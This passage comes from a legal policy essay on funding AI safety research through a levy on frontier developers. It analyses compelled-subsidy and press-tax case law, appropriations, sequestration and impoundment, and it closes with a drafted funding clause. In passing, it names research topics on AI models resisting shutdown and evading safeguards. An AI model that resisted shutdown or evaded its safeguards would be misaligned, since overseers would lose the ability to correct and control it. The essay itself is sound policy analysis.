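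The agency should divide the budget by last year's actual revenue, not a forecast. Forecasts of AI revenue could be badly wrong, and an annual levy would leave the error in place for a year, whereas the FCC can correct a bad forecast within three months. New York's act and the draft Great American AI Act already use the previous calendar year's revenue to decide who counts as a large developer. The statute could require developers to report that figure in the same filing, split into revenue from frontier models and all other revenue.

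## Choosing whose research the money pays for, and what payers can refuse to fund

The statute must also specify who receives the money and what they may do with it. Those choices largely determine whether a developer can challenge the levy as a compelled subsidy, however little the developer owes.

The main cases on compelled subsidies are about teachers, lawyers and farmers. None concerns a levy for safety research, so a drafter has to infer from them how a court would treat one.

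### Union fees, bar dues and fruit

In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), teachers who hadn't joined their union still had to pay it a fee equal to members' dues. The Supreme Court let the union spend this money on negotiating contracts and handling grievances, the work that justified the fee, but barred it from spending objectors' money on unrelated political causes. Courts call spending "germane" if it serves the purpose that justifies the charge.

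*Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990) applied the same rule to the compulsory dues of California lawyers. The bar could use dues to regulate the profession and improve legal services, but not to campaign for gun control. California's courts had called the bar a government agency, which would have freed it from the limit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because lawyers provided most of the bar's money and its role was essentially advisory. An AI safety institute funded by developers that mainly gives advice would risk the same limit, whatever the statute calls it.

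The Court was more lenient in *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), which concerned generic advertising for California peaches, plums and nectarines. Federal rules already made the growers market their fruit cooperatively, and five justices saw the advertising levy as one more part of that system. The growers also remained free to advertise however they liked.

Four years later, in *United States v. United Foods* (2001), six justices struck down the mushroom levy. Mushroom growers competed freely, with no wider system of regulation, and nearly all the levy money went on advertising. The programme's main purpose was therefore speech, so the government could not make growers pay for it.

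A drafter can make a research levy less like the one in the mushroom case by putting it in a law that also regulates frontier models, and by spending most of the money on something other than publicity. The levy would still only loosely resemble the one in the fruit case, because fruit growers sold their crop under joint rules, whereas AI developers compete with one another and would still do so under a duty to report safety incidents.

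### What the beef case requires

Every sale of cattle in the United States carries a charge of $1 a head. In the 2000 fiscal year, the national beef board collected over $48 million and spent over $29 million on domestic promotion, including advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Some ranchers wanted customers to prefer American or grain-fed beef, and objected that the advertisements treated all beef as equally good. A trial judge agreed with them and stopped the levy for everyone, including ranchers who were willing to pay.

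The ranchers lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the advertisements were the government's own speech, which nobody has a First Amendment right to refuse to fund.

Scalia based this on how much the government controlled. Congress had set the message, which was to improve the image of beef, and regulations added rules on content, such as a ban on naming brands without permission. The Secretary of Agriculture appointed half of the committee that designed the campaigns and could remove any of its members. Department officials attended the committee's meetings, reviewed the wording of every advertisement, and rejected or rewrote some. Scalia wrote that no more control was required, but he didn't specify how much less would be enough.

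Lower courts have since accepted much less. State beef councils may keep up to 50 cents of each dollar, and in 2016 a ranchers' group, R-CALF, sued over how Montana's council spent its share. During the lawsuit, the Agriculture Department signed agreements with Montana's council and later with others that let officials approve the councils' advertising, research plans, contracts and budgets in advance. The department could also cut off a council's money.

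The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld this arrangement in *R-CALF v. Vilsack* (2021). *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (Mansfield, 2021) reproduces the full opinion for a different lawsuit. The harder question was whether private groups' speech counted as government speech when councils funded them without a contract and no official had to approve what they produced. The judges held that it did, because regulations fixed the general message, officials could attend the meetings where councils discussed the payments, and the department could stop the money. The government had to have the power to control the speech, but it didn't have to use that power.

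State control was weaker still in *Delano Farms Co. v. Cal. Table Grape Commission* (California Supreme Court, 2018). Growers vote for members of the state's grape commission, and the state agriculture secretary appoints one of the top two candidates. Neither the secretary nor her staff helped approve the advertisements, which didn't mention the state. But her department had reserved the right to review messages in exceptional cases, and growers could appeal to the secretary.

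The court held that this was enough control to make the advertising government speech under the state constitution. JD Supra criticizes the decision, calling the state's control very limited and noting that nobody had ever used the appeal to challenge an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit had reached the same result for the same commission under the First Amendment in 2009.

These rulings suggest that a few formal powers of supervision would protect a research institute. However, in each case the legislature had decided the message in advance, such as that people should buy more beef or eat more grapes. A legislature can order a study of whether AI models resist being shut down, but it can't decide what the study finds. A law that paid for "research showing that frontier models are dangerous" would fit Scalia's reasoning better, but nobody should believe the results of that research.

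### Objections since Janus

In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), five justices overruled *Abood*. Mark Janus, an Illinois state child support worker, objected to paying about $535 a year to a union he hadn't joined. The Court held that even wage bargaining by a public union involves matters of public concern, and that stopping non-members from benefiting for free didn't justify the fee. A law that makes people subsidise private speech must at least serve a compelling interest that the government can't achieve by significantly less restrictive means.

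A research levy could easily meet the first half of that test, since preventing a biological attack is as compelling an interest as any. The second half is harder to meet, because a developer would argue that Congress could pay for the same research out of general taxes, without making anyone in particular subsidise it. The government could reply that charging the companies that create the risk is part of the purpose. That reply is reasonable, but it appeals to fairness, as did the free-rider argument, which failed.

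*Janus* did not overrule the beef and bar cases. The Reason Foundation's *Amicus Brief* in the grape dispute urged the Supreme Court to apply *Janus* to farm levies as well, noting that California's court had relied on *Abood* 34 days before *Janus* overruled it. The justices didn't take the case. In December 2025 they also declined to consider whether the First Amendment binds public unions because they receive dues through the government, a question that could have widened *Janus*, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Won’t Weigh Public Unions’ First Amendment Liability* (2025). Declining a case isn't a ruling on its merits, but the Court doesn't seem eager to extend *Janus*.

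Some lower courts enforce the limits on bar dues strictly. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit found that Louisiana's bar association had gone beyond its purpose by, among other things, tweeting about the health benefits of walnuts.

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 is closer to the AI case than any of these. Three Wisconsin dairy farmers object to a levy of 15 cents per 100 pounds of milk, which costs each of them up to about $12,000 a year. The *Complaint* (2026), filed for them by the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, argues that some of the money goes to a private body, the Innovation Center for U.S. Dairy, which works to reduce the industry's greenhouse gas emissions. The Center supported research, led partly by the Agriculture Department, on whether removing dairy cows would help stop climate change, and the farmers object to paying for a study of eliminating their own livelihood. An AI developer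 could similarly object to funding a study of whether governments should halt the training of larger models.

The farmers have a First Amendment claim, based on *Janus*, and a claim that the spending violates the dairy statute. The statute covers research on nutrition, on how well promotion works, and on other ways to expand demand for milk. Climate research is hard to fit into that list, so the statutory claim may be the stronger one. The drafter of an AI levy can prevent a similar claim by listing research on the dangers of the payers' products among the levy's purposes.

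The complaint also quotes the current Secretary of Agriculture, a defendant in the case, attacking "radical ESG demands" on dairies (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). Her lawyers would find it awkward to defend the climate work as the government's own message. Scalia dealt with a milder conflict in the beef case, where federal dietary guidelines advised people to limit saturated fat. He found the advertisements compatible with eating beef in moderation. An administration that disliked AI safety research could disown it much more plainly, so a levy whose only defence is government speech depends on the government's continued willingness to endorse the research.

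### When research becomes speech

Suppose a levy pays a university team $1 million to test whether people can retrain a developer's published model to help make a biological weapon. The team runs experiments and writes a paper. It might also warn the public or ask Congress for new laws, and the legal risk increases with each step.

Most of the $1 million would pay for salaries, computers and laboratory work. Making a developer pay for these is probably an ordinary economic charge, because an experiment doesn't express an opinion the developer could disagree with. The developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court described creating and sharing information as speech. But that case concerned a law restricting the use of information, not a charge to fund its production.

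Farm levies have paid for research for decades. California's grape commission spent $1.9 million on it in 2010–11, about 22% of the spending on its five programmes, but the growers who sued challenged only the promotion. The beef levy pays for nutrition studies. Courts haven't struck down this research funding, but that is only mildly reassuring, because few farmers would object to a cure for a grape disease.

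The paper is speech, and normally the researchers' own. The government's best defence is that publication is a small but necessary part of the programme, since other scientists have to check the results. If writing and publishing cost $20,000 of the $1 million, speech is clearly not the levy's main object, whereas it was in the mushroom case. But this argument depends on the idea of germane spending, which is less secure now that the Court has overruled *Abood*.

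A public warning is further from research. If the team held a press conference telling hospitals to stop using the model, the developer could reasonably say that it was paying for a campaign against its own product. The statute should instead have the researchers send their results to an agency official, who would decide whether to issue a warning in the government's name. The warning would then clearly be government speech. The researchers would still publish their paper, so the official couldn't hide the result by staying silent.

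Asking Congress for new laws is the riskiest use of levy money. The Ninth Circuit once let a pistachio levy continue even though some of the money paid for lobbying, but it would be unwise to rely on that ruling. Federal rules for the beef and dairy levies forbid using the money to influence government policy, and an AI levy should have the same ban.

The ban should cover only the levy's money. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials, partly because stations couldn't use even private money for them. A university that receives 1% of its income from the levy must stay free to lobby with the rest. The ban should also let researchers answer legislators' questions, since a legislature that pays for research will presumably want to hear about it.

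### Sending the money through the government

General taxes pay for much research that some taxpayers dislike. A taxpayer who thinks a government-funded climate study is wrong usually can't sue over it, because federal courts don't let people challenge government spending merely because they pay taxes. A developer billed for the levy has a much better chance of getting into court, since the bill shows exactly what it has to pay and the earmark shows where the money goes.

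Scalia wrote that it makes no difference to a compelled-subsidy claim whether the money comes from general taxes or a targeted charge. This helps a levy that pays for government speech, but it helps less with research grants because the resulting papers are usually private speech. Three dissenting justices thought a targeted charge restricts objecting payers more than a general tax does.

How the money reaches researchers should affect how a court sees the levy. Suppose a statute required each developer to pay 0.1% of its revenue to a named private institute. A developer with revenue of $60 billion would owe $60 million a year to a body whose opinions it might detest, much like the union fee in *Janus*. If the same $60 million went to the Treasury, and an agency then awarded grants to dozens of competing teams, the developer would be supporting a government programme rather than a particular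 speaker. That arrangement resembles ordinary science funding and is legally much safer, although the earmark still ties the payer to the research.

Open competition also makes the levy more like the fee in *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000). The University of Wisconsin charged every student a fee that helped to fund student groups, including political groups that some students opposed. The Supreme Court accepted that the groups did not speak for the university. It allowed the fee as long as the university distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint, and it objected to a rule that let students vote on whether to fund a group.

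Peer review under published criteria could serve the same purpose in a research levy. Reviewers would score how important the question is, how sound the method is and whether the team can do the work, but not whether the answer is likely to alarm or reassure people. A scientist who thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated would have the same chance of a grant as one who thinks they are catastrophic. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't vote on grants.

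*Southworth* concerned a university, where exposing students to many opinions is part of the purpose, so a court might not extend it to an industry levy. But neutral criteria would be worth having even if they had no legal value, because research done only by people already worried about AI will not persuade anyone else.

### Keeping officials away from the findings

Government control makes a levy easier to defend because it supports the claim that the speech is the government's own and answers the private nondelegation objection, under which officials must be able to overrule a private body. But an official who can approve every word of a report can also delete a finding that a model evaded its safeguards. The official might do this because the model's developer supplies software to the army, or because the president has just praised the company.

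A lawsuit can add to this pressure. When the ranchers sued over the Montana beef council, the government signed new agreements that gave it more control, and it won the case because of them. If a developer sued an AI safety institute, government lawyers would be tempted to offer the same remedy, which would mean official approval of every paper before publication. The institute might survive the lawsuit but lose its value as an independent source.

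Researchers have free speech rights of their own. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial judge struck down a contract term that would have let government officials block the publication of preliminary results from research on an artificial heart. Another court might not follow this ruling, but it suggests that tight control over funded research could prevent a lawsuit from a developer but prompt one from a university.

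The best compromise is to let officials control the spending but not the findings. An official would approve the annual budget and set the research topics within the statute's list, and could reject a proposed grant by giving written reasons. Once a grant was approved, nobody in the government could change, delay or suppress the results. The beef programme already works roughly this way for research. The Secretary approves each project, but when the U.S. Supreme Court described the programme, it mentioned approval of content only for promotional material.

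This division satisfies private nondelegation because a public official makes the decisions about public money. It doesn't turn research papers into government speech, so the levy's defenders would have to argue that speech is a small part of the programme, that it serves the programme's purpose, and that the grants are neutral. Those defences are less certain than the government-speech defence that saved the beef levy, but a drafter who wants credible research has to accept some of this risk.

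| | Agency writes or approves every report | Agency awards grants after peer review | Developers pay a private institute directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-speech defence | Strong | Weak for papers, strong for official warnings | Weak |
| Private nondelegation defence | Strong | Strong, if an official can reject a grant | Weak, if the institute sets its own budget |
| Other free-speech defences | Not needed | Speech is a small part; criteria are neutral | The work is germane to regulation |
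| Researchers' independence | Low | High, if no official can edit findings | High, unless payers sit on the board |

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute is required by statute to release findings within 90 days and to keep recommendations on policy and insurance coverage out of them. An AI levy could copy both rules and add a short period, perhaps 30 days, for the developer to check a paper for trade secrets and factual errors, but the developer should not be able to veto publication.

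Some AI safety research needs a limited exception to full publication. If the biological weapons study succeeded, publishing its full method might teach readers how to repeat it. The statute could let an official withhold those details but require the researchers' conclusion to appear on time, with a note that some details are missing. Without that requirement, the exception could easily become a general power to suppress embarrassing papers.

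The wording on the cover also matters. Many of the beef advertisements carried the line "Funded by America's Beef Producers", and some ranchers complained that it made them appear to endorse the message. Scalia found no evidence that anyone would connect the advertisements with those particular ranchers, but he did not rule out a challenge by a payer who had such evidence. There are so few large AI developers that readers could tell which businesses a line such as "funded by America's frontier AI companies" meant. It would be better to name the statute and add that the payers neither chose nor approved the findings.

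The fund should account for publishing and outreach separately from experiments. The trial judge in the beef case stopped the entire levy, and declined to order refunds because it would cost too much to work out what share of the money had paid for speech. If 2% of an AI levy went to a separate publishing budget, a court that objected to that spending could stop the 2% and let the experiments continue. Separate accounts would also make refunds easier to calculate, but refunding 2% would endanger the programme much less than an order to stop collecting.

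### Is it a tax on a few speakers?

A developer could also object to the levy itself on free speech grounds, however the government spends the money. The First Amendment restricts taxes that single out the press, or a small group within it, because a government could use such a tax to punish its critics.

In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The tax exempted each publisher's first $100,000 worth a year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the company behind the Minneapolis Star and Tribune paid about two thirds of the total. The Court did not find that Minnesota had meant to punish anybody. It held that a state needs a compelling reason to single out the press, or a few members of it, and that raising money isn't one, because the state could tax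 businesses generally.

The Court applied the rule again in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987). Arkansas taxed sales of general-interest magazines but exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals. Officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable, which made the tax even harder to justify.

In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), by contrast, the Court let Arkansas extend its general sales tax to cable television while leaving newspapers and magazines exempt. It did so because the tax applied to most goods and many services, reached about 100 cable systems, and didn't depend on what they showed.

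A levy on companies with more than $500 million in revenue looks harder to defend in court than Minnesota's tax on ink. It might have about five payers, fewer than the ink tax had, and one of them could easily owe most of the money. It is also a special charge rather than part of a general tax, and its threshold exempts every smaller competitor.

A levy on computing power or on revenue would still resemble a press tax that the Court struck down. Computing power is to a model roughly what paper and ink are to a newspaper, so a levy on it looks like Minnesota's tax. A levy on revenue looks like the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), a 2% charge on the advertising income of Louisiana newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen papers owed it, and nearly all of them opposed Senator Huey Long, whose allies had passed it.

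The developer would also have to show that it is a speaker, and courts haven't settled whether it is. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. But a year earlier the Supreme Court had treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as expressive. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to answer some questions and refuse others, so the government could lose on this point.

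A better reply is that an AI levy would charge developers because training very capable models creates the risks that the research studies. Minnesota singled out publishers to raise general revenue, though newspapers had no more to do with the state's expenses than shops or factories did. The Court's rule allows different treatment when a special characteristic of the taxed business justifies it, and in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the justices relied on this idea when they declined to apply the strictest test to special rules for cable companies. The levy would also cost the same whether a model was used to write political essays or design proteins, so no official would need to examine the model's output.

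This reply works well for a threshold based on training computation, which has at least a rough connection with what a model can do, but badly for the revenue threshold. If two developers train equally dangerous models and one earns $450 million while the other earns $550 million, only the second pays. Minnesota defended its exemption partly as a way of helping small newspapers, and the Court wasn't persuaded.

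A drafter should therefore make computation or capability the main test and set the revenue threshold low, perhaps at the FRONTIER Act's $50 million. Congress could justify that threshold as a way to avoid collecting small bills, since 0.1% of $50 million is only $50,000. More companies would pay, which would also weaken the comparison with Minnesota. The statute should avoid exemptions for "educational" or "medical" models, because officials would have to examine a model's output to apply them, as Arkansas officials had to examine the content of magazines. New York's exemption for colleges is safer because it depends on who develops the model.

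With these changes the levy would probably survive, because its payers are the source of the problem it addresses. Congress could reduce the risk further with a general tax on large-scale computing, which would reach banks, film studios and weather forecasters as well as AI developers. That tax would more closely resemble the cable tax, but most of its payers would have no connection with AI safety and would have good reason to join the developers in seeking its repeal.

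## Holding the money so that it can be spent

A levy can survive every challenge to its rate and recipients but still fund no research, because the power to collect money and the power to spend it come from separate provisions of law.

The Appropriations Clause of the Constitution prohibits taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act stops agencies from avoiding this ban by keeping the money they receive. It requires them to deposit that money in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deductions. Under another statute, a law makes an appropriation only if it specifically states that it does.

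Suppose a statute required developers to pay $100 million a year "for research on the safety of frontier models" and had no other provision about the money. The Commerce Department would collect the money and deposit it in the general fund, but could not use it to award grants. The statute also needs a clause crediting the receipts to a named account and a clause appropriating them.

A levy can also fail because the money is never collected. The draft Great American AI Act allows CAISI's director to charge fees by rule, so a director who opposed the research could delay the rule and collect nothing. A tax with a due date in the Internal Revenue Code depends less on one official, because developers must file a return and pay even if nobody sends them a bill.

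### Four places to hold the money

A drafter can choose among four arrangements. The first puts the levy into the general fund and relies on Congress to appropriate money for research every year, which is probably how the FRONTIER Act's fee would work. The second is a trust fund with a permanent appropriation, like the one that funds the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI). In the third, an agency keeps its fees in its own account, as in the Great American AI Act draft. The fourth leaves the money with a body outside the Treasury. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects auditors, works this way, although the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

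| | General fund, yearly appropriation | Trust fund, permanent appropriation | Fees in an agency account | Body outside the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the spending | Congress, by voting nothing; the executive, by delay | Congress, by passing a new law; the executive, by delay | The same as for a trust fund, if the agency needs no further appropriation | The body's board; any agency that approves its budget |
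| Spending caps | Research counts against them | Do not apply | Apply only if Congress appropriates the fees each year | Do not apply |
| Budget scoring | Levy counts as income when enacted; research counts as new spending every year | Income and spending count together in one bill | Fees offset the spending | Usually as for a trust fund |
| Automatic cuts | Only if Congress breaks a cap | Yes, unless the law exempts the fund | Yes, unless the law exempts the account | Possible |

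Spending caps are limits Congress sets on its total yearly appropriations. They applied from 2012 to 2021 and again in 2024 and 2025, and Congress can bring them back at any time. Under a cap, $100 million for AI safety means $100 million less for something else in the same bill, even though developers have already paid for the research.

Fees don't remove this problem if the agency still needs a yearly vote to spend them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, but its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* still has a chapter of proposed appropriations legislation. The phrase "without further appropriation" in the Great American AI Act draft would avoid the yearly vote.

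Scoring is the official estimate of how a bill changes the deficit. If a bill both imposes the levy and permanently appropriates the proceeds, the score counts the income, but not all of it if the levy is an excise tax. Companies deduct excise taxes from their taxable profits, so estimators assume that income and payroll taxes fall by roughly a quarter of what the new tax raises. A bill that raised $100 million and spent $100 million would be scored as adding about $25 million to the deficit. To avoid this, the drafter could spend less than the levy raises or find a saving elsewhere.

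Automatic cuts, called sequestration, currently take 5.7% a year from most non-defence programmes that have permanent appropriations and no exemption. A $100 million research fund would lose the use of $5.7 million. Dedicated funds and fee accounts can generally use the withheld money in later years, so the cut would delay research rather than cancel it. An explicit exemption protects a fund more reliably than keeping its cash outside the Treasury, which did not stop the White House budget office from applying the cuts to the accounting board in 2013.

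### A $51 billion fund with almost nothing to spend

The Nuclear Waste Fund has its own account, like a trust fund, but Congress still has to appropriate the money every year. A 1982 act made the federal government responsible for burying spent fuel from nuclear power stations. In return, utilities paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. The government was supposed to have a repository ready by 1998.

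In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site, over the state's opposition. The Obama administration ended the repository programme in 2010, but utilities still had to pay about $750 million a year. They sued, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the Energy Secretary had failed to determine whether the fee was adequate, which the act required him to do every year.

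The Energy Department tried again and estimated that the fund would finish between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus. Silberman (2013), in *Natl Assoc., Reg. Util Commiss v. Department of Energy*, called this range "absolutely useless" for deciding whether the fee was right. The department had also assumed that a repository would open somewhere other than Yucca Mountain by 2048, although under the act it could not consider any other site.

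The department warned that suspending the fee could shift the cost to future electricity customers. Silberman replied that any change in the fee affects future customers, and that it was unfair to make utilities pay for a plan that didn't exist. He ordered the Secretary to propose to Congress that the fee be zero until the department could make a lawful assessment or Congress passed a new plan. The utilities would still have to pay for disposal eventually.

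The Secretary sent the proposal in January 2014, and the court then refused to rehear the case, according to National Law Review's *DC Circuit Denies Rehearing Nuclear Waste Fee Decision*. Collection stopped that May, as Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* records.

The fund has kept growing without the fee because the government invests the balance in Treasury securities. It held nearly $38 billion in 2018 (RadWaste Monitor, *DOE Pledges Annual Summary of Nuclear Waste Fund Finances*, 2018). By 30 September 2025 it held $51.4 billion, after earning $1.9 billion in investment income that year (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*).

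Congress appropriated $12.04 million from the fund for each of 2025 and 2026, and the Department of Energy requested the same amount again in its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The fund earns this much in a little over two days. The appropriation pays mainly for managing the investments, administering the disposal contracts and guarding the Yucca Mountain site. About 97,000 tonnes of spent fuel from commercial reactors still have no permanent disposal site.

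Nevada's opposition is the main reason there is no repository, but the budget rules also discouraged appropriators from funding one. Fee revenue reduced the deficit whether or not anyone spent it, while spending on the repository counted against the limits on yearly appropriations. Appropriators therefore had to cut other energy programmes to fund the repository, but could leave the fee revenue in the fund without cutting anything. A research levy without a permanent appropriation would create the same incentive to leave the money unspent.

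The act's requirement to review the fee every year also gave the utilities a way to stop paying once the programme had ended. If an AI levy's rate depended on the cost of an approved research plan, a hostile administration could cancel the plan, and developers could then ask a court to suspend the levy. A rate or dollar amount fixed by Congress would be harder to suspend. Developers would still have a fair complaint if they had to pay into a frozen fund, so the statute needs to make sure somebody spends the money.

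### The consumer bureau's funding

Congress tried to avoid yearly funding votes when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders and other financial companies. The Federal Reserve Board "shall transfer" to the Bureau whatever amount the Bureau's director determines is reasonably necessary, up to a cap. The money comes from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System.

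Lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding violated the Appropriations Clause, and lost 7–2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. Congress does not have to fix the exact amount or vote every year. He noted that the first Congresses had let the Post Office and customs officials spend the fees they collected. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought this definition would let Congress give up its control over spending.

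A permanent appropriation for AI safety research should easily meet Thomas's test, because the levy is an identified source and research is a designated purpose. But the ruling settled only that the Bureau may receive the money, not what should happen if its leaders don't want it.

In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind other agencies, concluded that "combined earnings" meant what was left after interest expenses. The Federal Reserve's interest expenses had recently exceeded its income, so on this reading the Bureau could not lawfully request any money. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal District Court Clarifies CFPB Injunction, Rejects OLC Funding Theory* (2025), the government told a court that the Bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026 and that a ban on spending without an appropriation would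 then restrict its work. The Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, also ran the White House budget office and was trying to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff.

Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the opinion on 30 December 2025. She held that "earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve takes in before expenses. Judge Edward Davila agreed in March 2026 and permanently barred the Bureau from relying on the opinion, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026).

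On 25 September 2026, Judge Ann Aiken of Oregon became the third judge to reject the opinion. She noted that it deducted interest but not the Federal Reserve's other costs, so its figure wasn't profit either. She also ruled that the director has a duty to request the money, and that refusing to do so violated the separation of powers by taking over Congress's control of spending. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes this as the first constitutional ruling in the dispute.

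Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that reading "earnings" as revenue creates a problem under the Appropriations Clause. The argument has some force, because the Federal Reserve normally pays its surplus to the Treasury and has none to pay when it makes a loss. But Thomas's test is whether Congress identified a source of public money, and revenue is as easy to identify as profit. "Earnings" is ambiguous, but three judges in different courts have now read it the same way.

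It is unclear whether a higher court will review the question. Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila’s Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported an appeal in May, but National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, published after Aiken's ruling, states that the Bureau has not appealed any of the three decisions. In June the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate order that stopped the Bureau from firing nearly two thirds of its staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026).

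The Bureau has kept its funding, but only through repeated lawsuits. Vought requested money under protest because courts had ordered him to. Aiken declined to issue an order about funding for 2026 because the fiscal year was almost over. Congress cut the Bureau's funding cap by almost half in 2025, and a House committee has approved a bill to put the Bureau under yearly appropriations, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

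A research levy can avoid both weaknesses that Vought used. The statute should appropriate the gross amount collected, so that nobody can argue about what counts as earnings. The appropriation should also take effect without an official having to ask for the money.

### Research money withheld in 2025 and 2026

Impoundment is the refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money only in limited circumstances and after sending Congress a special message. If the president proposes to cancel spending, the government can withhold the money for 45 days, and must then release it unless Congress has agreed to the cut.

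The Trump administration has twice sent such a proposal so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up, a tactic known as a pocket rescission. The first, in 2025, covered $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to block it. The second, in September 2026, covered nearly $1 billion of domestic programmes, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found the second illegal, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *GAO ruling on Trump's $800 million pocket rescission explained*, which draws on Associated Press coverage. A pocket rescission works only on money with an expiry date, so a research fund can avoid the tactic if its money never expires.

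Another way to withhold money is through apportionment, the process by which the White House budget office releases an agency's money in instalments. The office attached binding footnotes to federal education research money, requiring the research institute to follow a presidential order on diversity programmes and an approved spending plan. A judge ruled against the footnotes in September 2026. At the time, the office was still withholding more than $465 million, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026).

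An administration can also remove the people who award grants. The Trump administration cut these staff at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which studies how to make medical care safer and more efficient, and grants slowed down. This violated the 1974 act, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, published on 7 October 2026. GAO accepted that an agency can choose which research projects to fund from a lump sum, but not that it can withhold the money altogether. Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* put the amount withheld at $78 million.

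Congress had already tried to fix this for 2026 by requiring the health department to give AHRQ enough staff to spend its appropriation. FABBS's *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026) reports that the administration ignored the requirement. By August, AHRQ had awarded less than 10% of the $214.1 million Congress had provided for its main research programme.

GAO's findings don't release money by themselves. GAO may sue, but it had not sued the Trump administration when Healthcare Dive covered an earlier finding about medical research grants. It is unclear whether researchers can sue in its place. At an early stage of the foreign aid case, the Supreme Court thought the 1974 act probably barred the kind of lawsuit that aid groups had brought.

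Researchers whose grants are cancelled may also struggle to get them restored in court. The Supreme Court indicated in 2025 that claims for money owed under a grant generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but usually can't order an agency to resume a programme. In November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order protecting researchers who argue that the government cancelled their grants because of the viewpoints they expressed, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026) reports that an appeals court barred a mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out.

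Researchers have done best when Congress wrote a specific prohibition. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health tried to cap its overhead payments to universities at 15%, which would have withheld about $4 billion. A federal appeals court blocked the cap, largely because Congress had expressly banned such caps after a similar proposal in 2017, according to Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*.

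Nearly all the money in these disputes came from general taxes, but some came from a fund supported by an industry levy. AHRQ used the trust fund behind PCORI to pay for 16 centers that train health researchers. That fund receives both a levy on insurers and general revenue, according to UNC Greensboro's *PCORI Meeting Notes April 6* (2026). The centers' funding period ended in December 2025. In July 2026 AHRQ told them the money was no longer available because it had cancelled the programme and the contract through which it paid them.

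In *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards*, Cope (2026) points out that the fund still had the money, which never expires, and that AHRQ made it unavailable by cancelling its own contract. Cope has an interest in the dispute because she works for AcademyHealth, an association that represents such researchers, but she reproduces the letter, and its wording supports her account. No court has decided whether an agency may do this. For now, the case shows that neither an earmark nor a permanent appropriation guarantees that researchers get paid.

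AHRQ's centers were paid from the 20% of the fund that goes to the health department. The rest goes to PCORI, which GAO describes as a non-profit that is not a government agency. AHRQ cancelled its open grant competitions in March 2026, but PCORI staff were still advising university researchers that year on how to apply for PCORI funding. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that money is harder to freeze when a body outside the executive branch spends it.

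### A release clause for a hostile executive

A drafter can combine the protections that have worked into one clause:

> An amount equal to all receipts from the levy, before any deduction, is appropriated for each fiscal year for the research listed in this Act. These amounts shall remain available until expended and be exempt from apportionment and sequestration. The Director shall obligate at least 80 percent of each year's receipts within 18 months after that year ends. If the Director obligates less, the Secretary of the Treasury shall pay the shortfall to the Institute within 30 days, for grants for the same research.

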